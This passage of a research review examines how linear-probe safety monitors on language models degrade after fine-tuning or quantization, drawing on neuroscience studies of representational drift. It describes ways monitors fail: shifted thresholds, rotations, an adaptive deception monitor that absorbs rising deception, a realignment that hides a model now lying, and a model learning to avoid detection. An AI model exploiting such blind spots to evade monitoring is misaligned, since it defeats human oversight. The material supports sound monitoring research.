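Adding this direction made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with one computed from the reasoning model's own activations. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the representation and connected it to a new behaviour. The evidence covers one model, and the direction was active in so many contexts that it can't be the whole mechanism behind backtracking.

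The disagreement is partly about what "new" means. Fine-tuning can keep a feature's direction but change which inputs activate it, as with refusal, or how later layers use it, as with backtracking. A crosscoder may produce an exclusive latent in the first case and a shared one in the second, even though the model has learned something in both. The stronger claim that fine-tuning created a feature requires evidence that the base model did not represent the property at all.

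To test whether fine-tuning created a feature, researchers can train probes for the property it represents on the activations of both the base and fine-tuned models, using the same text. If the probe works on the fine-tuned model but fails on every layer of the base model, the feature is probably new. Success on the base model is harder to interpret, because a probe can combine several old features into a property that the model never represented as a unit. Steering the base model with the probe's direction would help show whether its later layers already use the property.

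A more demanding test is to block the suspected old feature during fine-tuning, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. With the feature blocked, misalignment remained absent even through a second pass over the data. The paper also cites two earlier attempts that only penalised use of the misaligned features. Both failed, in one case because the same trait developed along other directions. Fine-tuning may therefore reuse an old feature because that is easy, and create an alternative when using the old one is penalised.

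Reuse of existing features better explains most behaviours studied so far, including refusal, personas and implanted false beliefs. But most of these cases involve light fine-tuning on subjects the pre-training text already covered. The best candidates for new features are latents tied to things the base model had hardly seen, such as chat markers or an unfamiliar programming language. Long reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to form new features, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are most useful when fine-tuning makes up a larger share of total training.

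## How neural codes drift in the brain, and how they can still be read

Brains also keep changing after they have learned a task. In representational drift, neural responses to the same stimulus or task change gradually while behaviour stays stable. Neuroscientists usually measure drift with a decoder, typically a linear probe on the activity of many neurons. They fit the decoder to one day's recordings and test it on later days, as a developer might test an old monitor on a new model.

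### Drift in parietal, olfactory and visual cortex

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where the colour of the walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right. They had already learned the task and performed it almost perfectly throughout. The researchers used calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, to record from the posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps to turn what an animal sees into movement. In other mice, suppressing activity around this region cut accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, so the mice apparently needed the neural code that was changing.

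On any one day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about the trial type, meaning the wall colour and the turn that went with it. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. Most changes were gains or losses of selectivity, and fewer than 5% of neurons switched from preferring one trial type to the other. The population as a whole looked much the same each day, and a decoder refitted each day worked about equally well.

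Drift was more severe in the olfactory cortex, which receives signals about smells. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues used implanted electrodes to follow 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days (*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, 2020 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2021). Every eight days, they presented the same four or eight odours. Only 2.8% of the neurons responded stably throughout. A neuron's responses on one occasion explained 94% of the variance in its responses later the same day, 52% after eight days and 8% after 32 days. The accuracy of a decoder that used the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff fell from 74% to 33%, where chance was 25%. The population's response to an odour rotated by about 1.3° a day, after correcting for variation within each day.

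These mice were not performing a task, so the main experiment could not show that behaviour stayed stable. A separate experiment paired one odour with a foot shock. The mice kept withdrawing from that odour and not from others, even though its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. But the mice may have recognised the odour through other brain regions, several of which receive stable signals directly from the olfactory bulb.

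The evidence in humans is less direct. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes in more than 30 sessions over a year. The scans were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each session, they fitted a model that predicted a voxel's response from the orientation and scale of the patterns in an image. The predictions got worse in all eight people as the number of sessions between fitting and testing increased.

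Most of this decline disappeared when the researchers subtracted each voxel's average response in each session. The voxels' baseline activity had mainly changed, with little sign of a change in which images they preferred. The similarities between responses to different images did not detectably drift. However, each voxel contains many neurons, so the scans can't show whether individual neurons changed their preferences as the mouse neurons did.

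### Codes that stay stable

Other codes barely drift. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that neurons in the olfactory bulb, which sends signals to the olfactory cortex, kept relatively stable responses to odours over months. In *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals*, neurons in the motor cortex and the striatum, two regions involved in movement, kept their relationship to movement for at least 20 days when the researchers compared activity during the same behaviour, such as eating. Other studies of the motor cortex have found unstable neurons, and *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, a review, notes that estimates of a neuron's preferred direction depend strongly on measurement noise.

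Stability can also depend on the stimulus. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, showed mice both moving stripes and natural movies. According to *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024), responses to stripes in primary visual cortex are stable across weeks, while responses to movies change considerably. A decoder tested only on stripes would therefore seem more durable than it is. A monitor has the same problem if its developer tests it on simple examples and then uses it on complicated ones.

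### Behaviour, excitability and learning as causes

Some apparent drift may come from changes in the animal's behavior. Many neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are active only when the animal is in particular places. Pettit, Yuan and Harvey (2022), in *Hippocampal place codes are gated by behavioral engagement*, found that this code degraded extensively when mice stopped engaging with a task, even though they kept moving through the same virtual environment. If mice lose interest over the weeks of an experiment, a researcher could mistake the degraded code for drift.

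People also change how they look at a familiar picture. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eye movements of 14 adults in six sessions over about three weeks. A person's gaze on the same image differed more when the sessions were further apart. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each image that the person had looked at less and fed the dimmed images to CORnet-S, an image-recognition network modelled on the visual system. The network's weights never changed, but activity in all four of its layers differed more between distant sessions than between close ones.

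That result shows that a change in input can look like drift in a fixed system, but it doesn't show how much of the drift in real brains comes from such changes. Dimming an image is a crude substitute for an eye movement, and the researchers rescaled the network's distances, which removed information about the size of the effect.

Changes in behaviour do not seem to explain all of the drift. Driscoll and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity from the mouse's position, running and other variables, but a model fitted on one day still failed weeks later. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) controlled the conditions more tightly. Mice ran on treadmills through a virtual maze while a cone over the nose delivered identical smells, according to a university news report (Touchstone, 2025). The hippocampal code still drifted, and differences in behaviour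 or sensory input had no detectable effect on the rate.

Drift may not require changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, although these are the obvious internal cause. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, Haimerl and Machens (2025) simulated 2,592 neurons with fixed connections and changed only their excitability, by randomly adjusting each neuron's firing threshold from day to day. When a neuron becomes harder to excite, it inhibits its neighbours less, and their preferences shift as they begin to respond to stimuli that it used to cover.

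In this simulation, the correct fixed readout kept working. A decoder fitted statistically to one day's activity stopped working, but one fitted to many days was close to optimal. An experimenter's decoder can therefore fail while the brain's own readout still works. Haimerl and Machens also propose a test of their explanation. If only excitability changes, a neuron's preference can move only a limited distance, whereas in their simulation of noisy learning it could eventually end up anywhere.

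The olfactory recordings don't fit the simplest version of this explanation well, because fitting a decoder to several days of data did not improve it. But the recordings averaged only about 63 neurons per mouse (379 / 6) and covered five test days, so a good long-term readout may have existed but been undetectable. In the hippocampus, more excitable neurons drifted less. This suggests that excitability affects drift, although the correlation alone doesn't show causation.

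Continued learning may also cause drift. When Schoonover and colleagues presented odours every day, responses to them drifted by 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar odours. After daily exposure stopped, the rate for the familiar odours rose to 1.0°. The researchers suggest that the olfactory cortex keeps learning new smells and overwriting its representations of old ones.

New experiences don't always speed up drift, as they should if learning always worked this way. When Driscoll and colleagues taught mice two additional wall patterns, the rate of drift from day to day didn't change, even though most of the neurons that responded to the new patterns had recently responded to the old ones. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv report that new experiences in a different setting reduced drift (*Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*). Other neurons also partly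 control drift. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) markedly reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting neurons in another part that sends signals to it (*The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*). Drift may well have different causes in different regions.

### Why some drift is harmless

A linear readout computes the score s = w·x + b, where x is the neurons' activity. If drift changes the activity by Δx, the new score is

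w·(x + Δx) + b = s + w·Δx

Only the part of the drift that lies along w affects the readout. If Δx is at right angles to w, then w·Δx = 0 and the score stays the same, however large the drift is. Neuroscientists call the directions at right angles to w the null space of the readout.

Suppose a readout detects left turns from two neurons, A and B, with w = (1, 1), b = 0 and a threshold of 2.5. The table shows three ways the activity might change.

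| Change | Left trial | Score | Right trial | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| B takes over from A | (1, 3) | 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| A goes silent | (0, 1) | 1, a miss | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Both baselines rise by 1.5 | (4.5, 2.5) | 7 | (2, 2) | 4, a false alarm |

When B takes over from A, Δx on left trials is (−2, 2) and w·Δx is 0, so the readout is unaffected. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time would still report that A had lost most of its preference for left turns and B had gained one. When A goes silent, nothing compensates and the readout misses left turns. When both baselines rise, every score increases by 3, so raising the threshold to 5.5 fully repairs the readout. This last case resembles the baseline shifts in human visual cortex.

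The example also shows why the similarity of old and new activity is a poor guide to whether the code can still be read. The score on left trials stays the same when B takes over from A, even though the cosine similarity between the old and new activity is only 0.6. When both baselines rise, right trials produce a false alarm despite a cosine similarity of 1.

Driscoll and colleagues point out that drift can be mostly harmless even if neurons don't coordinate, because in a space with many dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to w. If w has length 1 and the drift is random with length L across n neurons, the typical size of w·Δx is L/√n. With 100 neurons and a daily drift of length 2, the score typically shifts by 0.2 a day. But if each day's drift is independent, the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching 0.2 × √100 = 2 after 100 days. If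 left and right trials have scores 4 apart and the threshold is halfway between them, a shift of 2 is enough to cause errors, so a large population delays the failure of a fixed readout but does not prevent it.

### How long a fixed decoder lasts

In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalysed Driscoll and colleagues' recordings to test how harmful real drift is. For comparisons across days, they used four mice, each with 101 to 146 neurons that they could follow through seven to ten sessions over one to two weeks. A decoder fitted and tested on the same day located a mouse in the 4.5-metre maze with an average error of 47 centimetres, compared with about 150 by chance. When tested on a different day, the decoder had a larger error, which grew with the time between fitting and testing.

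A decoder could not avoid the effects of drift by relying on the best neurons. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode the task well on a given day, but at most 1% of neurons stayed in the top 10% throughout.

Rule and colleagues then measured how closely the drift aligned with particular directions in neural activity, on a scale where 0 is the average for random drift and 1 is perfect alignment. The average alignment was 0.36 with the directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial, and 0.15 with the directions that encoded the mouse's position. Random drift would exceed about 0.07 on the second measure only 5% of the time. So although the drift followed trial-to-trial variation more closely, it was not confined to the null space, and it interfered with the code for position more than random drift would.

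They also looked for a single set of weights that would work on every day. If p_d is the mouse's position on day d and x_d is the neurons' activity, the long-term decoder minimises the total squared error

Σ_d ‖p_d − w·x_d‖²

In all four mice, this decoder was accurate on every day it covered, though slightly but significantly less so than separate daily decoders. It did much better than a similar decoder did on simulated random drift. The researchers could match the result for three of the four mice by restricting the simulated drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total. Drift may therefore be limited to some directions, leaving others free for a stable readout.

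The researchers fitted this decoder to excerpts from all the sessions. Its success shows that a durable readout existed, but nobody could have found it from the first day's data alone. In the two-neuron example, w = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1) both separate left from right perfectly at the start, but only the second still works at its original threshold once B takes over from A.

How long a fixed decoder remains useful also depends on how precise it must be. Driscoll and colleagues' fixed decoder only had to distinguish two trial types, and it stayed above chance for more than a week, but they concluded that better performance would probably require a readout that changes with the code. Rule and colleagues expect drift to replace the parietal code entirely over months.

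In *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings of 617 parietal neurons and 1,053 visual neurons. Neurons that shared more of their information about the task or stimulus with other neurons tended to keep their preferences longer. In most comparisons, this sharing predicted stability better than the strength of a neuron's response to the task did. A decoder could give such neurons more weight, although Heiney and colleagues did not test whether this would keep it working for longer.

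### Readouts that adapt

Instead of looking for permanent weights, a readout can keep adjusting them. Rule and colleagues used the least mean squares rule, which corrects the weights a little after each error:

new w = w + η (target − score) x

η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the weights w are (1, 1), drift has changed the activity on left trials to (1, 2), and the correct score is still 4. The old weights give a score of 3, so the error is 1. With η = 0.1, the new weights are (1.1, 1.2) and the score rises to 3.5. Repeating the step brings it closer to 4.

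In one mouse followed for 12 days, this rule kept the position error within 3% of the long-term decoder's. Across all the mice, the weights changed by about 10% a day. Reaching the same accuracy on simulated random drift required changes of 93% a day, which is further evidence that real drift is structured. Larger populations need smaller changes. With 1,238 neurons combined from different mice, less than 4% a day was enough.

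The rule requires the correct answer as an input. Researchers can supply it, since they know where the mouse is. A brain region would have to get it from elsewhere, for example from the difference between an expected and an actual outcome.

*Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) studies a decoder that is given the correct answers only on the first day. After that, it relies on correlations between neurons, because neurons with similar preferences tend to fire together. If neuron A used to fire with B and now fires with C, its preference has probably moved towards C's. But if all the preferences rotate together, the correlations stay the same, because they depend only on differences between preferences. The decoder therefore also uses its estimate from the previous day and an assumption about how drift usually happens.

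The researchers compared two kinds of drift, adjusted so that both would scramble the code in the same number of days. In gradual drift, every neuron's preference shifts slightly each day. In sudden drift, a few neurons jump to new preferences while most stay the same. If five of 100 neurons jump, their correlations with the neurons they used to fire with collapse, and the other 95 provide a fixed reference for working out the new preferences. If all 100 shift slightly, each change is hard to distinguish from noise and there is no fixed reference. In the simulations, the decoder always performed better with sudden drift when the population size and drift rate were the same, though its errors accumulated over time with both kinds.

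Real drift appears to combine gradual change with sudden jumps. Micou and O'Leary attributed 73.6% of the changes in Driscoll and colleagues' parietal recordings to jumps, and 57.8% of those in Marks and Goard's visual recordings. Each estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the difference between the regions could be due to chance (p = 0.127). The experiments also used different tasks, and sessions were about a day apart in one and a week apart in the other. A neuron whose responses changed quickly but smoothly between two sessions would appear to have jumped, so the percentages are less certain than the finding that drift isn't purely gradual.

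Micou and O'Leary emphasise an unavoidable weakness of this kind of adaptive decoder. It observes only neural activity, so it can't reliably distinguish a change in the code from a change in the outside world. If two neurons begin to fire together, they may have come to respond to more similar things, or the animal may be encountering two things together that it used to encounter separately.

### Realigning a brain–computer interface

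A brain–computer interface records neural activity and uses a decoder to control a device, such as a cursor or an artificial limb. Like a monitor on a language model, the decoder is outside the system it reads. It can fail because neurons start responding to different things, or because an electrode moves and no longer records the same neurons.

In a 2020 study that Rule and colleagues cite, Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues addressed this problem by realigning the recorded signals. Monkeys moved a cursor with signals from implanted electrodes, and the researchers introduced severe, abrupt disturbances into the recordings. Their method summarised the activity of all the electrodes as a few shared patterns, then rotated the new patterns to match the original ones so that the original decoder would work again. The monkeys regained good control of the cursor, and the method required no information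 about which movements they intended.

For example, if a disturbance turns the patterns by 90°, turning them back restores the old coordinates, so the decoder can keep its weights. But if the monkey moves equally often in all four directions, the overall shape of the activity is a square. A square looks the same after any quarter turn, so the shape alone can't determine the right rotation. Degenhart and colleagues resolved this by treating the electrodes whose contribution to the patterns had changed least as fixed points.

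Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, simulated a readout that continuously tracks the main patterns of activity and learns only within them. The simulated readout handled changing activity well, but it needed a target signal, and its tracking works only if the patterns change slowly compared with its updates.

With a brain-computer interface, the monkey also sees the cursor go astray and can change its own brain activity to compensate. Godin and Thivierge note that monkeys learn new responses quickly when these use existing activity patterns, and more slowly when they require new patterns. A language model does not compensate for its monitor's errors in this way. If developers trained it on the monitor's output, it might learn to avoid detection instead.

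### How far the comparison with language models goes

Brains and language models can both preserve information while the units that carry it change. Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022), in *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, found that the hippocampus still represented which environment a mouse was in, although most of its cells change what they respond to over days. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that drift within single cortical regions looked like a rotation or reflection that preserves the distances between activity patterns. McCann's copies of Pythia differed in a similar way, and dictionaries fitted to one model can describe the same subspace with different latents.

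In the olfactory cortex, however, the similarities between responses to different odours also changed over 32 days, so no rotation could have fully restored the old code. A developer can't assume that a rotation will fix a monitor either, and has to measure how well the old and new activations match after the best rotation.

Neural drift interests neuroscientists because behaviour stays the same, whereas developers fine-tune a model to change what it does. Some of the resulting changes in features are the purpose of the training, and a realignment that cancelled them would hide what the developer wants to know. Late pre-training is a closer match to drift, since Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement held steady while the latents behind it changed.

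Another difference is what reads the code. When developers train all of a model's weights, the same training loss corrects the earlier and later layers together, so the later layers resemble an adaptive readout that always has access to the correct answer. An external monitor receives no such corrections. Its closest counterpart in neuroscience is the experimenter's fixed decoder, not the brain region that normally receives the signals. The brain's ability to cope with its own drift is therefore no reason to expect a monitor to keep working when a model changes.

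In other respects, models are much easier to study. A model with frozen weights changes only when somebody updates it. A developer can keep a copy of the old version, run both versions on identical text and record every activation exactly. Neuroscientists can't go back and test an earlier state of the brain on a new stimulus. They record a small, noisy sample of neurons and have to establish that these are the same neurons as before. Much of the uncertainty about drift comes from these limits, so model developers have less excuse for leaving such questions open. They still have to keep the input the same, though. CORnet-S showed drift-like changes when its input changed, even with frozen weights, and a monitor's scores can shift in the same way when users start to write different prompts.

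A brain can perform a task steadily while a decoder fitted to its activity fails, so steady performance by a model is weak evidence that its monitor still works. Measuring w·Δx, the change in the monitor's readout, on examples that should and should not trigger the monitor is more useful than measuring the similarity of whole activations. Fitting a probe to several checkpoints at once, much as Rule and colleagues fitted their long-term decoder, could favour directions that have already stayed stable through some training. This is only a hypothesis for models, since the same approach failed in the olfactory cortex and a future update may change directions that past updates did not.

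The numbers measured in brains do not apply to artificial networks. A drift of 1.3° a day has no equivalent in training steps. The modest overlap between drift and the position code in mice can't be used to predict the effect of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may directly change the property that a monitor reads. Neurons' preferences change in jumps, but this is not evidence that a model's features do. Micou and O'Leary suggest that artificial networks might be easier to read over time if training concentrated its changes instead of spreading them over many weights, but they did not test this.

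Adaptive readouts also carry a risk, which is greater for a safety monitor than for a brain. Suppose a monitor for deception normally flags 1% of a model's answers and adjusts its threshold to keep that rate constant. If fine-tuning makes the model deceptive in 5% of its answers, the monitor will correct for the increase as if it were drift, raising its threshold until it again flags only 1% and misses most of the deception. Researchers can use labelled examples from the new model to tell whether its code or its behaviour has changed, which they can't do from the monitor's scores alone.

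## What happens to a fixed monitor when the model is updated

An update can worsen a fixed probe's performance by changing how it ranks inputs or by shifting its scores relative to the threshold. Researchers usually measure ranking by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can keep the same AUC after an update but start raising far too many false alarms.

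### Rotations and shifts

Suppose a probe for harmful requests has w = (1, 0) and b = 0. A harmful request has the activation (3, 1) and a harmless question about chemistry has (1, 3), so they score 3 and 1. An update then rotates the activation space by about 53°, which turns (x, y) into (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y). The harmful request moves to (2.6, −1.8) and the harmless question to (3, 1). The harmless question now scores higher, 3 against 2.6, so no threshold can flag only the harmful request. A new probe with w = (0.6, −0.8) would restore both old scores.

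Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a formula for whole sets of inputs. If harmful and harmless scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are d′ standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the two classes form round clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the separation along the old w shrinks to d′ cos θ.

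A shift adds the same vector to every activation. By the w·Δx argument from the brain recordings, this changes every score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In the table, harmless scores start with a mean of 0 and harmful scores with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold stays at 2.33.

| Change | AUC | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
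|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| Direction rotates by 60°, harmless average stays at 0 | 0.76 | 1% | 9% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |

A developer who tracks only AUC would notice the rotation but miss both shifts. If they tracked only false alarms, they would notice when scores rise, but might mistake the near-absence of false alarms in the last row for an improvement.

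### Frozen probes after twelve kinds of update

Duan tested frozen probes on two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. There were four monitors, for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. The refusal monitor used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound unsafe, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The high-stakes examples came from synthetic templates.

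Five of the twelve updates were kinds of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, safety and privacy, and three more merged those adapters into the weights. The last was a QLoRA safety adapter. For each model and monitor, Duan fitted five probes at each of six layers, using overlapping samples of the training data. Three kinds of quantized checkpoint were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells. Every probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update, and Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop.

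| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Final AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

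Of the quantized cells, 1.9% had a large drop. Duan suggests that the gap between quantization and fine-tuning arises because only quantization is meant to keep the model's outputs the same. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so a developer can't protect a monitor by keeping the adapter separate.

Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the cells as independent. The LoRA interval, 39.8 to 47.0%, is based on 720 cells, but these come from only six training runs, three on each model, and each group of five probes was tested on the same prompts. Counting each group as a single result widens the interval to roughly 35 to 52%, even before allowing for the shared adapters. The same adjustment gives about 40 to 67% for QLoRA, which had two training runs.

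The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models and easily survives this correction. The claim that QLoRA is the most damaging update does not survive it, and is also based on comparing a safety adapter with the average of safety, privacy and general adapters, so the purpose of the training may explain some of the difference.

### Why privacy probes fared worst

The monitors differed widely in how often they failed.

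| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | Large drops | Final AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Probes that start with a lower AUC lose more of it, and part of this difference comes from the AUC measure itself. If a rotation leaves each probe with 80% of its separation d′, then by Tsatsos's formula the privacy probe's AUC falls from 0.848 to 0.794, while the refusal probe's falls only from 0.993 to 0.975. The same geometric change therefore counts as a failure only for the privacy probe.

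This doesn't explain the whole difference. If the median changes are converted to d′, the privacy probe lost about 31% of its separation and the refusal probe about 8%. Duan suggests that personal details are a narrow property, close to the surface of the text, and may occupy directions that fine-tuning displaces easily. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models on handling personal information.

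Duan takes the refusal result as a sign that developers can retrain a behaviour without degrading the monitor for it. But the refusal probe learned to predict whether a prompt was safe, not whether the model would refuse it. Retraining could change which prompts a model refuses without changing how well it recognises unsafe ones.

Duan also measured recall, the share of positives that a probe catches, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The median loss ranged from 3 percentage points for refusal to 12 for high stakes. With 1,000 examples split evenly between the classes and 30% held out for testing, the test set has at most about 150 negatives. A 1% rate therefore allows only one or two false alarms, or less than one for the smaller refusal dataset. These figures are too noisy to show how a monitor would perform at a strict threshold.

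To test whether fine-tuning had erased the properties or only moved them, Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the model typically still represents the property in a form that a linear probe can read, but along a different direction. The median gives little information about the worst cases, which matter most for a safety monitor.

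### Predicting which monitors will fail

A team with many monitors may not be able to retest all of them at once. Duan therefore trained regression models to predict each probe's change in AUC from information available before testing the updated model. The inputs included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the average positive and negative activations.

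A simple table of averages, such as the average drop for LoRA at a given layer, can predict much of this. Duan compared the predictors with eight such lookup tables. Each test held out one update, monitor, model or family of updates from training. The scores below are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

| Left out | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
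|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The predictor beat the tables by Duan's chosen margin of 0.05 in every test except the one that left out a model. That exception matters because developers want to know about models they have not yet tested. There were only two models, so each predictor in that test learned from just one.

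The best result, which was for an unseen family of updates, is probably too favourable. When Duan left out LoRA, merged LoRA stayed in the training data, and the two gave nearly identical results. The predictor's inputs also included each adapter's purpose, so it could use the merged privacy adapter to predict the effects of the separate one. The lookup tables did not include purpose. Leaving out both families together would be a fairer test.

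The predictor can still help a team decide what to check first, though it can't show that the remaining monitors are safe. When the team could retest only 30% of the cells, ranking them by predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did.

### Mapping the new activations back

Duan's repair keeps the probe and changes its input. The developer runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts, which gives pairs of activations φ(x) and φ′(x). They then fit a matrix A that maps each new activation close to the old one. One way to do this is to minimise

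Σ ‖Aφ′(x) − φ(x)‖²

After that, the old probe h computes h(Aφ′(x)) for each new input x. In the rotation example, A would rotate the space back by 53°, and the old w would again give scores of 3 and 1.

Duan tested probes after model updates in 216 cells. The probes needed no repair in 105 cells, and realignment was enough in the other 111. Privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmfulness probes also recovered fully. Duan used separate prompts to fit the realignment maps and to test the probes.

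Two controls suggest that the correct pairing matters. One replaced A with a random rotation, and the other fitted A after shuffling the pairing of old and new activations. Both made the probes much worse. But the standard for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.60 would count as repaired at 0.71.

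A map that restores old scores may also hide a real change in the model. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents deception and the second represents questions about tax. The old model answers tax questions honestly, with the activation (0, 1), but fine-tuning makes it lie about tax, with the activation (3, 1). The score from a probe with w = (1, 0) correctly rises from 0 to 3. If the developer fits the map A on tax questions, A turns (3, 1) back into (0, 1), and the score returns to 0 even though the model is still lying.

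This is less of a problem when the label depends only on the input. A request for someone's address contains the same personal information whichever model receives it, so the old score is a sensible target. All four of Duan's main monitors had labels of this kind. Their recovery is therefore weak evidence that a deception monitor could be repaired, because the correct label for deception depends on what the new model does.

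### Thresholds that fail while AUC holds

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how often a probe raises false alarms when its threshold stays fixed, which Duan's tests did not. Shire and Kim made 18 comparisons across 16 public model updates, testing two of the updates on a second dataset. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one.

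False alarms at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than 90% in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so every probe would have met Duan's criteria. The table gives five of the results.

| Update | New false-alarm rate divided by old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
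| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO model to final chat model | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

For the first Mistral update, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a ratio of 17.4 instead of 15 because it averages the ratio over many random splits of the harmless prompts.) Users would soon notice that the system was blocking ordinary requests. The later Mistral update is more dangerous because the monitor raised fewer alarms while missing far more harmful prompts.

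The spread of the harmless scores also changes, so a shift in their average does not fully explain the changes in the false-alarm rate. In 22 cells from the second half of the study, the false-alarm rate moved noticeably. A model that used only the new average predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 9 of these cells, and a model that also used the new spread did so in 17.

Fine-tuning runs on a single Mistral model show why the direction of a shift matters more than its size. After 25 steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the average harmless activation had moved by 51 units, measured in standard deviations of each coordinate. The movement was almost at right angles to the probe, with a cosine of 0.041, but it still shifted the average by about 2.1 along the probe's direction. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, moved the average by 29 units with a cosine of −0.0013,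 which shifted it by only 0.04 along the probe, in the opposite direction.

Averaged over layers, the false-alarm rate was off by a factor of about 10 after safety training and 1.6 after general training. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once, so the evidence that the two kinds generally differ is thin. Longer training did not lead to larger errors, and the largest came after 25 steps, the shortest run.

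How often thresholds fail depends on the set-up. Eight of the ten large increases in false alarms came from the first nine comparisons, most of which moved from a base model to a chat model and in which the researchers gave chat models plain text without the usual conversation markers. In the other nine, mostly updates between chat models with their normal format, false alarms at least doubled in two and fell sharply in one. When the researchers read only the last token in those nine, instead of averaging over the user's message, false alarms no longer doubled in any and fell by at least half in two more, but the researchers also changed the layer and the probe's settings.

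Shire and Kim also tested Duan's repair, using two kinds of map because Duan had not specified how to fit A. A penalised linear regression kept AUC high but left the false-alarm rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. A map restricted to rotations and reflections left the rate off by that much in 13 of the 27. A repair that succeeds by Duan's standard can therefore still leave a monitor that flags far too much or too little.

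### Large updates that left AUC almost unchanged

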